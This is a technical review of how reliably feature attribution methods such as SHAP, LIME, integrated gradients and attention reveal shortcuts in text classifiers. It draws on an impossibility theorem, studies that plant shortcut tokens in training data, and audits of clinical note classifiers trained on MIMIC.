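A method that gives a high score to a harmless drug, or to the name of a form, may still describe the classifier correctly. Researchers have tested this in many ways by changing the text and checking whether the model's output changes as they would expect from the scores. Some methods find some kinds of words almost every time, but even for a single word, the results vary with the type of model and the method's settings.

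### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, treats the reading of a score as a hypothesis test. A user looks at the scores for one case and decides whether a small change to a feature would affect the output. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting an effect that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding none. Both refer to the worst case among all the models the user might be dealing with. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for turning its scores into a decision,

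specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing by coin toss, without the scores, gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. So no way of reading SHAP or integrated gradients can guarantee better results than guessing.

A model with a single input shows why. Suppose the input is blood sugar, the patient's value is 8 and the baseline is 5. Completeness forces the score to equal the output at 8 minus the output at 5. Here are four invented models:

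| Model | Output at 5 | Output at 7 | Output at 8 | Output at 9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A and B have the same score, but only B's output changes when blood sugar changes slightly. D has a positive score, yet raising the patient's blood sugar would lower its output. A and C behave identically near 8 but have different scores. Adding inputs does not solve the problem, because a linear method treats each feature of an additive model as if it were the only one.

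The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the baseline data lies outside the range the user cares about. It also assumes that the user cannot rule out models like B and D, whose outputs are a few straight lines joined at corners. Ordinary neural networks can represent such functions, but linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly, cannot. The theorem does not cover leave-one-out, LIME or the gradient, because none of them is complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes.

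The problem also arises outside contrived worst cases like D, which training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of random curves, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, none of which contained text. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

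People do draw the inferences that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and others concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how a treatment changes survival. That conclusion may be true, but the scores could not establish it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question about the model and then running it on changed inputs. Suppose the output cannot change faster than a known rate L. If we try n random changes to one feature, each no larger than δ, we detect an effect of size ε with probability

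1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. The cost grows exponentially when features change together, and ten features need roughly 20,000 runs.

### Words are present or absent

Bilodeau and colleagues' proof covers features like blood sugar, which can take any value in a range. They think it would extend to discrete features with "more than a few distinct values", but a word has only two, present in the note or absent.

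The argument fails for a model that adds up a separate term for each word. If the baseline is a text without the word, completeness makes the word's score equal to the drop in output from deleting it, which is what the user wants to know. If the method uses background texts and a share p of them contain the word, the score is (1 − p) times that drop. The score still has the correct sign, and it is zero only if deleting the word doesn't change the output.

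The trouble returns when words interact, as they do in any language model. Consider three classifiers that all output 0.30 for a note with both "metformin" and "diabetes", and 0.0255 for a note with neither:

| Output if only one of the words appears | Change in output when we delete "metformin" | Shapley value of "metformin" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (one word is enough, as in the running example) | 0 | 0.137 |
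| 0.163 (each word adds the same amount) | −0.137 | 0.137 |
| 0.0255 (the model needs both words) | −0.2745 | 0.137 |

Two words can have the same score even though deleting one changes nothing and deleting the other removes the whole rise in the output. A word can also score zero because it has two effects that cancel, if it raises the output next to one phrase and lowers it equally without that phrase.

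Scores for words can mislead for much the same reason as in the theorem, but the remedy is easier because testing the effect of deleting a word takes only one extra run of the model. The theorem applies more directly to integrated gradients on embeddings, because embeddings vary continuously and the result extends to groups of features, such as all the numbers that represent one token. But few users want to know what happens when an embedding changes slightly.

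### Planted tokens

We can't tell from this how often scores mislead in classifiers that people actually train. To measure that, we need models whose dependence on certain words we already know. Words that human annotators have marked as evidence aren't enough, because a model can reach the annotators' answer without relying on those words. Sarpong and Commey see avoiding this problem as the main advantage of planting a shortcut in the training data.

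Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in three datasets: SST-2, which contains short sentences from film reviews; IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times longer; and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. In the simplest version, they inserted a new token, "#0" or "#1", at a random place in a text and set the label to match. In another version, these tokens determined the label only if another special token was present. In a third, both tokens appeared and their order determined the label. Real shortcuts can also span several tokens. Bastings and colleagues cite sentiment classifiers that largely ignored the text of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", although "3" alone does not indicate the review's sentiment.

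The altered texts made each dataset 20% larger. Bastings and colleagues trained two types of model on the enlarged datasets. One was BERT, a transformer, and the other was an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word. They then tested both on texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens. Accuracy was at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, so the trained models must have been using the tokens.

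For each method, they measured precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted. They counted the top token for a one-token shortcut and the top two for a two-token shortcut. The ranges below cover all three datasets. The integrated gradients figures use a mask token as the baseline for BERT and an "unknown word" token for the LSTM. The LIME figures use 3,000 altered copies of each text.

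| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length of the vector) | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

LIME nearly always found the single token in both models. Gradient times input always found it in the LSTM but usually missed it in BERT. The plain gradient was the best method for BERT and among the worst for the LSTM. Its precision on the LSTM was near 0.5, which typically means it found only one of the two tokens.

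Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. For BERT on IMDB, replacing the mask baseline with a padding token cut the one-token precision of integrated gradients from 0.99 to 0.28. Averaging the derivatives for each embedding, instead of taking the length of the gradient vector, cut the gradient method's precision for BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4. LIME's precision on the toxic comments was 0.67 with 100 altered copies per text and 1.00 with 3,000.

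Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient's length to anyone who suspects that a simple combination of tokens determines BERT's output, although it does not show which class the tokens favour. They did not test SHAP, leave-one-out or attention, and they trained only one model for each condition. The planted tokens were unusually easy to find because they were new to the vocabulary and fully determined the label.

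### Actor names in GPT-2

Ordinary words with a weaker link to the label make a more realistic test. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) replaced an actor's name in about 0.3% of 24,862 training reviews, so that one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify the reviews.

A few dozen altered reviews were enough to lower the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 84% with the original name to 54% with the "negative" name, and on negative reviews from 70% to 33% with the "positive" name. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every test review that contained the name but had the opposite of its usual label. Even a name that appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews, and matched its usual label only 80% of the time, lowered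 accuracy by 4 percentage points. A rare drug name in a hospital's notes could plausibly mislead a classifier in the same way.

Eshuijs and colleagues then traced how the name affected the output. They ran the model on pairs of reviews that differed only in the name and copied internal signals from one run into the other. A few attention heads in the later layers carried most of the effect. These heads pushed the model towards a label based on the name, before it had processed the rest of the review. Eshuijs and colleagues built a new attribution method that traces these heads' decisions back to tokens, and report that it detects shortcuts well. Switching the heads off greatly reduced the effect of the names and did little harm to the rest of the classification.

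### Attention to "a" and "the"

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested attention weights on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only the articles could predict the labels, so an LSTM with an attention layer that reached 97% accuracy must have used them. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. Over eleven training runs, their share of the attention averaged 10.3%.

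In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and the rest were irrelevant. When the informative articles were in the first half, they made up 4.1% of the words and received 15.9% of the attention on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 25.7 percentage points. In one run, almost all the attention went to the informative articles, so someone who had trained only that network would have concluded that attention works very well. When the informative articles were in the second half, some networks gave the irrelevant articles a larger share of the attention than their share of the words.

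A likely reason is that an LSTM's internal state at each word contains information about the words around it. The attention layer can therefore detect "the" in a review from the state of a neighbouring word.

This result is relevant to the dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to Jain and Wallace does not apply to it, because Zhou and colleagues did not alter the attention weights after training. They also used nearly the same network as Wiegreffe and Pinter. Defenders of attention can still point out that it is a real step in the computation, and the GPT-2 attention heads that reacted to actors' names support this view. But Eshuijs and colleagues identified those heads by intervening on the network, and the attention weights alone would not have shown which heads mattered.

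Zhou and colleagues also tested classifiers that first select some words and then predict from those words alone. These classifiers selected the articles almost perfectly in the simple experiment, but in the harder one they sometimes selected irrelevant articles too.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The researchers in all of these experiments knew which words to look for, but a hospital that buys a classifier usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation in image classifiers, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They linked one class to a spurious signal, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to images from other classes made the model assign more than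 85% of them to the linked class.

Attribution maps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the model relied on it, but they did not reliably reveal the blur. They also sometimes highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Across methods and datasets, scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and from 0.41 to 0.81 for models that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it, perhaps because a sharp, unusual object gets high attribution scores whether or not the model relies on it.

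They also compared the maps of affected and normal models on images without the tag, to simulate a user who has never seen the tag. They conclude that the maps give no reliable warning, but their figures are less clear. For most methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. However, this difference cannot reveal a tag that is not in the image, and a user with only one model has no normal model to compare it with.

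An experiment with 200 people supports the same conclusion. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. For models that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with a gradient-based map, whether or not the participants had heard about possible signals. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, knew about the signals and saw the results of a different method, which tests the model for concepts that a person names in advance.

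In a hospital note, an odd code such as "F12" corresponds to the tag, and a reader can see and question it. The blur corresponds to a property such as the note's length or style. This property is not contained in any single token, so colouring the tokens will not show it clearly.

### Larger language models

In tests on larger models, researchers mostly remove the words with the highest scores and measure how much the output changes, instead of planting words. One flaw, which Zhou and colleagues point out, is that a word appears useless in such a test if another word can take its place, as "metformin" and "diabetes" can for each other in the running example.

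In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found another flaw in a popular version of the test, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and checks how well the shortened text preserves the original output. Suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but the test keeps an average of 2.4 words for the first and 1.64 for the second. The first may do better simply because more of the text is kept.

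Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same share π of the words:

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words and sᵢ is the score of word i. In the example, α = ½ turns the second list into the first, and the apparent difference disappears. Huang and Chan applied the corrected tests to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two open chatbot models. When the test kept the high-scoring words, no method consistently performed best. When the test removed those words, their new method did well.

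*DMDIntel* (2026), which also proposes a new method, reports that masking the words integrated gradients scored highest in hate speech sharply reduced the models' accuracy, so those words mattered. But integrated gradients concentrated on a narrow set of openly toxic words and overlooked others that mattered through their context. This fits the planted-token results, in which integrated gradients usually did better with one token than with two. However, researchers who propose a rival method have a reason to look for such failures.

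### Comparing scores with interventions inside a model

Attribution methods can also score a model's internal features instead of its input words. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) extracted features from GPT-2 Small with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity of one layer as 32,768 features, most of which are zero for any given text. They trained two small classifiers, one linear and one neural, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features, and scored the features with SHAP. They then turned features up or set them to zero in GPT-2 itself, and measured how much this shifted its next-word prediction toward "wonderful" or "awful".

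When the researchers increased each of 116 features, the correlation between a feature's average SHAP score and the size of the effect was 0.26 for the linear classifier and 0.28 for the neural one. The scores did not predict whether the effect was positive or negative. For the neural classifier, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

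Xie and Al-Moubayed also set features to zero in 100 individual sentences. Among the features active in a sentence, that sentence's own SHAP scores correlated with the size of the effect at 0.20 for the linear classifier and 0.08 for the neural one, and with its direction at 0.14 and 0.09. Scores averaged over many sentences correlated somewhat better with the size, at 0.29 and 0.37, but tended to indicate the opposite direction.

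Some of the disagreement behind these low figures probably comes from comparing different models, not from errors in SHAP. The SHAP scores explained the small classifiers, while the interventions measured effects on GPT-2's own output. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison deliberately, but a feature can help a classifier predict sentiment without affecting the text GPT-2 generates next.

Their last experiment used pairs of sentences with a known difference. They either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the one emotional word from a sentence. They measured how well SHAP scores separated the features that had changed from those that had not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. SHAP reached 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions.

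Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem with images, where attribution maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Absences matter in medicine. For example, the pneumonia model predicted a lower risk for patients without a blood urea nitrogen test. An attribution map can't highlight a word missing from a note because there is no token to colour.

### Explanations that favour one class

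Most methods explain one class at a time. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that this can make the chosen class look more likely than the model predicts. In its example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, and the discharge summary includes the phrase "denies chest pain". The word "denies" counts against a return, so it ranks low in an explanation of that class. A reader who sees only the top-ranked words, "chest pain", would think the patient has an 80% chance of returning.

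Jethani and colleagues call this leakage, because the selection of words can give away the class even when the full text does not. They tested for it on heart signals, retinal images and discharge summaries, where the model predicted whether the patient would return within 30 days. They kept only the top-scoring parts of each input and gave them to a separate model trained to work with incomplete inputs. In all three datasets, when the methods were used to explain the true outcome, the selected parts often predicted it better than the complete input did. Either the selection added information about the outcome, or the separate model worked better with less input. They think leakage explains most of the effect, because the effect was much smaller for methods that cannot leak on average.

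A hospital does not know the true outcome in advance, so it would explain the predicted class. On average, such explanations cannot predict the outcome better than the full text does, but they can exaggerate the prediction for individual patients. Jethani and colleagues describe a clinician at the start of a shift who has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. If the model predicts death with a probability of 52%, the highlighted parts may leave out most of the evidence that the patient will survive.

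They propose methods that look for the words that best preserve the probabilities of all the classes. These did better on average for the heart signals and the retinal images, but not for the discharge summaries. On the summaries, the average log-likelihood was −0.614 for LIME, −0.615 for ordinary SHAP, −0.618 for the best of the new methods and −0.635 for integrated gradients, compared with −0.693 for a constant guess of 50%. These scores correspond to a typical probability of 54% for the correct answer with LIME and 53% with integrated gradients, so the choice of method made little practical difference for this clinical text model. In a model with two classes, a simpler precaution is to colour the words that count against the prediction as clearly as those that count for it.

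### From one score to a rule

Even a correct score describes a single occurrence of a word. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) measured what goes wrong when people generalise from such scores. In one film-review sentence, SHAP gave "memorable" a score of 0.48 and "for" a score of −0.02, which might suggest that strongly positive words get high scores and that the model ignores words like "for". Neither pattern held reliably across the test data. Only 3.1% of the words more positive than "memorable" scored at least 0.48, and a rule that held for 90% of these words would have to allow any score from −0.01 to 1, a range too wide to be useful. Only 64% of the common function words scored between −0.05 and 0.05, and "same" scored −0.82 in "They felt like the same movie to me".

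To learn whether a classifier relies on "metformin" in general, we therefore need the word's scores in many notes, including some that mention diabetes and some that do not.

### Which uses the evidence supports

The evidence best supports using scores to check whether a classifier relies on a particular visible word that someone already suspects. LIME with enough samples did this well for both BERT and the LSTM, and the gradient's length did it well for BERT. The evidence is weaker for shortcuts made of several words, and there is little reason to expect scores to reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of. The evidence does not support ruling out a word because its score is low, or trusting a score because several methods agree.

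An attribution method can work on one model and fail on another, so Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend testing it first. Suppose a hospital suspects that its classifier uses the form name "F12". It can insert an invented code into some of the training notes so that the code is linked to the diagnosis, train a second classifier of the same type, and confirm that this classifier uses the code. If the attribution method does not rank the code near the top, a low score for "F12" in the original classifier should not reassure the hospital. If the method does rank the code near the top, a high score for "F12" is a good reason to delete the name from some real notes and rerun the classifier, because only the change in output shows whether the classifier depends on the name.

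## Which shortcuts have been found in classifiers of clinical text?

Tests with planted tokens can show whether an attribution method finds a shortcut, but not which shortcuts clinical classifiers use. Researchers have looked for these in real notes, with evidence of varying strength. Some found that a model makes more errors on notes that mention a particular thing, which is only a correlation. Others found that an irrelevant word gets a high attribution score. A few edited the notes and showed that the model's output changed.

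Many of these studies use MIMIC, a database of anonymised records from one hospital in Boston, so the habits of that hospital's staff may affect several of the results below.

### Alcohol, smoking and drug use

Doctors often record a patient's use of alcohol, tobacco and drugs together, in a short section called the social history. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave such sections from MIMIC-III to language models and asked whether each patient was a current drug user, a past user, or neither. They measured the false-positive rate, the share of patients without recorded drug use whom the model labelled as current or past users.

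Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, made this mistake in 66.2% of the notes that recorded alcohol use and in 28.8% of the others. The rates were 61.1% for notes that recorded smoking and 29.8% for those that didn't. People who drink or smoke may well be more likely to use drugs, but the task was to report what was written in the note. A false record of drug use can stigmatise a patient.

These figures show only a correlation, because the notes of people who drink may differ in other ways. Sakib and colleagues therefore removed the mentions of alcohol and ran the model again. The false-positive rate for the alcohol notes fell from 66.2% to 55.2%, so the output depends on those mentions. But the edit also lowered the rate for the other notes, from 28.8% to 25.2%, so the gap only shrank from 37 to 30 percentage points. Most of the gap must have another source. Mentions of smoking may contribute,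 but removing those instead of the alcohol mentions lowered the rate for the alcohol notes only to 64.1%. Removing the alcohol mentions may also have left clues behind. If the edit deletes just the word "alcohol" from "occasionally uses alcohol", the remaining "occasionally uses" could suggest drug use.

Sakib and colleagues tried several remedies, with these false-positive rates:

| Model and remedy | Notes with alcohol use | Other notes | Gap in points |
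|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37 |
| Llama 70B, three worked examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 37 |
| Llama 70B, up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 35 |
| Llama 70B, warning against assumptions | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35 |
| Llama 70B, step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27 |
| Llama 8B, before fine-tuning | 73.1% | 37.4% | 36 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on similar notes | 32.4% | 12.2% | 20 |

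Every remedy reduced the errors, but only step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning noticeably narrowed the gap between the two groups of notes. The examples and the warning reduced errors almost equally in both groups, making the model more cautious about reporting drug use without much changing its reaction to alcohol. Sakib and colleagues report only false positives, so their results don't show how many real drug users the more cautious versions missed. Llama3-Med42-70B, a version of Llama adapted to medicine, had a wider gap than the general model, with false positive rates of 66.9% and 16.2% when given three examples.

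In the alcohol notes, Llama 70B also had a higher false-positive rate for men (71.2%) than for women (53.7%). Sakib and colleagues conclude that models appear to use gender as an inappropriate signal, but this evidence is weaker because they did not edit the patient's gender. The percentages are consistent with groups of 104 men and 41 women, so chance could explain much of the difference. In notes without alcohol use, the rates for men and women were nearly the same. Another model, Qwen-72B, erred more often about women (68.3%) than men (60.6%) in the alcohol notes.

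### Age and gender in admission notes

In *What Do You See in this Patient?*, Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) edited the patient's gender, age and ethnicity in 9,829 MIMIC-III admission notes and tested three language models that predict diagnoses and death in hospital. For each version of a characteristic, they changed or added the mention in every note, kept the rest of the case the same, and averaged the predictions.

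All three models predicted a slightly lower risk of death when the note described the patient as transgender. For PubMedBERT, the average predicted risk was 32.6%, compared with 33.3% for men and 33.5% for women. Only seven patients in the training data were described as transgender, and van Aken and colleagues think the word affected the predictions because most of these patients were fairly young. If so, the word acts as a proxy for age, and an older transgender patient could receive too low a risk score.

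The models differed most in how they used age. The risk predicted by one model, CORe, closely followed the death rates in the training data, including many of their random peaks and dips. BioBERT's predictions barely changed with age until the note contained the label that MIMIC uses for any age over 90. The two models predicted death almost equally well, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

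Van Aken and colleagues measured how a classifier's output changed after an edit to the text, but averaging these changes can hide large effects. An edit that raises the prediction for some patients and lowers it for others may leave the average unchanged. The researchers did not edit mentions of drugs or co-morbidities, although their procedure would work for those too.

### Notes written after the diagnosis

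Doctors write a discharge summary when they already know what was wrong with the patient. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much easier this makes diagnosis. They took emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV and asked four language models to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. The models read different texts about the same 1,053 patients. A simpler classifier based on weighted word counts did the same task:

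| Text about the patient | Language models, average accuracy | Word-count classifier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 35.0% |
| Reconstruction of what staff knew on arrival | 25.4% | 33.1% |
| Summary that a language model wrote from the later record | 39.7% | 48.1% |
| History section of the discharge summary | 45.3% | 55.1% |

Zhu and colleagues found similar differences when they repeated the experiment with the language models on other patients from the same collection. However, not all of the gain comes from hindsight, because MIMIC does not contain the notes that emergency doctors write on arrival, and the reconstruction therefore lacks the patient's own account of the illness. For this reason, they treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

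They then tried to find the words responsible. Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered the language models' accuracy by 3 to 5 points on every text but left the gap unchanged. They also deleted one class of words at a time from the summaries, such as words about treatment or tests, and retrained the word-count classifier. Its accuracy changed by less than 1 point each time. With all of these classes deleted, it still reached about 50%, compared with 36% from the main complaint.

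The result shows only that the treatment words were replaceable, because retraining allowed the classifier to learn other words in their place. The original classifier may still have used them. The words with the most weight were mainly descriptions of symptoms, synonyms and abbreviations, such as "melena" (black stools caused by bleeding) for bleeding in the gut. A patient could have reported this symptom on arrival, or a doctor who already knew the diagnosis could have chosen to mention it.

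Zhu and colleagues also found that the word-count classifier was more accurate when they masked diagnosis names with a placeholder (52.5%) than when they deleted them (49.1%), because the placeholder itself became a clue. The same could happen in any test that trains a model on masked notes.

Zhu and colleagues cite an audit by Yang and others, which found that language models infer rare diseases from treatments mentioned in notes written afterwards. That makes sense for a drug used for only one rare disease, but a common antibiotic would reveal much less.

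Clinical notes can also reveal the outcome a model is meant to predict. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, studied models that predict whether a patient will go home the day after spinal surgery. A note from the day of the operation may already mention the plan to send the patient home. The researchers trained a language model on the notes, scored the words with SHAP, and masked words that had extreme scores and appeared on a prepared list of discharge terms. They then trained other models on the masked notes.

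A revealing word that was not on the list would have stayed in the notes, however high its score. The rule for choosing notes may also have revealed the answer. It allowed only notes from the day of surgery for patients who went home the next day, but allowed notes from later days for those who stayed longer. A phrase such as "second day after surgery" would show that the patient had stayed longer.

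Cho and colleagues report that masking made the models more conservative and their probabilities more accurate. Three of the four models trained on masked notes never predicted a next-day discharge. Their figures imply that about 4% of the patients in this evaluation went home the next day, compared with about 22% in the earlier one. Average error is lower when the outcome is rare, so the comparison of accuracy before and after masking is not reliable.

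### Who wrote the note

Hospitals often send patients with a particular condition to particular members of staff, who have their own habits of writing. A classifier can then learn to recognise the writer instead of the condition. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, describe this problem with a causal diagram:

- Y is the patient's condition.
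- C is the caregiver who writes the note.
- X* is everything the note conveys about the condition that does not depend on who wrote it.
- X is the finished note.

Arrows run from Y to X*, and from both X* and C to X. Y and C are also correlated because the condition affects who treats the patient. This correlation can change between hospitals, while the arrows stay the same. A classifier that used only X* would therefore keep its accuracy at a new hospital, but the data contain only X.

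Their remedy is to estimate how each caregiver would have written every patient's note, and to train on all these versions. With N patients and K caregivers, training minimises

(1/NK) × Σᵢ Σ꜀ ℓ(h(xᵢ(c)), yᵢ)

where xᵢ(c) is patient i's note as caregiver c would have written it, yᵢ is the patient's condition, h is the classifier and ℓ is its error. Every condition now appears in every style, so the style no longer helps to predict the condition.

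Confounding makes these versions hard to produce. Feder and colleagues imagine a caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the readings. A program that imitated this caregiver's notes might invent high readings for a patient whose blood pressure is normal. They therefore matched patients with similar drugs and laboratory results. In the main hospital experiments, they produced embeddings of notes instead of readable text:

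xᵢ(c) = xᵢ,earlier + (xⱼ − xⱼ,earlier)

Patient j is a match for patient i, and caregiver c wrote patient j's discharge summary. The formula takes the change from patient j's earlier note to that summary and adds it to patient i's earlier note. It assumes that matched patients' notes would change in the same way if the same caregiver wrote their summaries.

Feder and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-III and tested them on notes from other hospitals. One task was to find personal details left in anonymised notes. The standard model's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged details that are correct with the share of all details found, fell from 79.3 on MIMIC-III to 66.9 at the other hospitals. The remedy raised the score at those hospitals to 71.9. When the task was to recognise medical conditions, the remedy raised each of the two shares there by more than 7 points. It made little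 difference on MIMIC-III, where the caregivers' styles remained useful clues.

Hospitals differ in more than writing style, so the drop in performance alone does not show that style caused it. The success of the remedy makes style a more likely cause. Adding notes generated by a language model without matching did not help in the task with personal details (66.5), so the gain did not come just from having more data. But Feder and colleagues did not report how a prediction changes when the same patient's note is rewritten in another style.

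### High scores on irrelevant words

The other studies start from attribution scores. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* used 467 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones. A model predicted whether each patient's stay was longer than the median, and LIME listed the ten most influential tokens for each of 20 summaries. The most frequent tokens included underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". After the researchers filtered out such tokens, the list included "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy", an examination of the bladder with a camera.

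The filtered list looks more medical but does not necessarily describe the model better. "No" can matter, as in "no fatigue", and "Your" may come from the patient instructions at the end of a summary. The length or wording of those instructions could be related to the stay. Removing the first one or two tokens on LIME's list sharply lowered the model's confidence, and removing tokens after the third or fourth made little further difference. The top tokens therefore affected the output, but a reader who interprets all ten will probably read too much into the rest.

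In another test, the researchers wrote a plausible note about a woman with diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and chest pain. LIME produced 500 versions with random tokens missing and based its scores on the model's outputs for them. The model assigned a probability above 0.75 of a long stay to 86 versions (17.2%), although some were close to nonsense. One had lost the word "chest" and most of the planned treatment. The researchers do not report the model's output for the intact note. If it was also high, many of the 86 versions may have kept the words that mattered. Predicting a long stay would be reasonable for a note that still mentioned a chronic disease and nitroglycerin, a heart drug.

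Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification*, applied LIME to safety incident reports from the maternity units of an American hospital. Their classifier sorted the reports into seven types, such as medication, equipment and laboratory tests, and was correct for 75.4% of 126 test reports. In a report about incorrect doses, LIME highlighted "doses" and the names of two painkillers, "ketorolac" and "ibuprofen". In another report, correctly classified as equipment, LIME highlighted "our", "handle" and "or".

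A third report concerned equipment, but the classifier assigned it to medication, and LIME highlighted "pitocin", "pump", "available" and "use". Staff use a pump to give Pitocin, a drug that starts or strengthens labour, so its name can easily appear in a report about a missing or faulty pump. "Pitocin" was also one of the five most common influential words for the medication type, so the classifier had probably learned that reports naming this drug are usually about medication. However, Chen and colleagues show only the word's high score. They did not delete it from the report to see whether the classifier would then choose equipment.

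Two graduate students judged whether any of the highlighted words in each report were relevant to the predicted type. The classifier was correct for 84% of the reports with a relevant highlighted word and 52% of those without one. This difference could help staff decide which predictions to check, but it is not independent proof that irrelevant words cause errors, because a report is less likely to contain words relevant to the predicted type when the prediction is wrong.

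### Conditions that occur together

There is little direct evidence on co-morbidities. A related example comes from automatic coding, in which software reads a discharge summary and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). *Multi-stage Retrieve and Re-rank Model for Automatic Medical Coding Recommendation* (2024) describes a model that deliberately uses information about which codes tend to occur together. In one case, a patient had overdosed on heroin and had a cardiac arrest. The correct codes included cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood, and a do-not-resuscitate order, but the summary did not explicitly mention either. The full model predicted both codes, while a version without the co-occurrence information missed them.

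The researchers changed the output by removing part of the model, not by editing the text. They also chose the case to illustrate a benefit. Shock often accompanies cardiac arrest, so the inference was sensible, and in this case it was correct. The same association could make the model add the wrong code for a patient who had a cardiac arrest without shock, but one successful case can't show how often this happens.

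Incomplete labels make such errors hard to count. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (2020) found signs that the hospital's coders had missed some common conditions in MIMIC-III, including up to 35% of cases for some codes. If a model correctly infers a condition that the coders missed, the evaluation counts it as an error. Conversely, a model that learns which conditions the coders tend to leave out will appear more accurate.

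A condition in a note may even belong to someone other than the patient. *An integrated approach for rare disease detection and classification* tested several models on Spanish reports about children. One report mentioned tetralogy of Fallot, a heart defect, because a fetus in the mother's earlier pregnancy had had it. The child had no rare disease, but none of the models gave that answer. This single example doesn't establish that the mention caused the error, but deleting the sentence about the earlier pregnancy and rerunning the models would be a simple way to test it.

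*MedEinst* (2026) comes closer to a direct test of co-morbidity. It pairs patient descriptions that have identical symptoms but differ in one detail of medical history. In one pair, the patient has previously had either a collapsed lung or a blood clot in a deep vein. Either condition can matter to a doctor diagnosing new symptoms. A clot in the leg, for example, can travel to the lungs. A model that ignored the difference could therefore miss the correct diagnosis, whereas with alcohol and drug use, the error was that the other condition affected the model's output at all.

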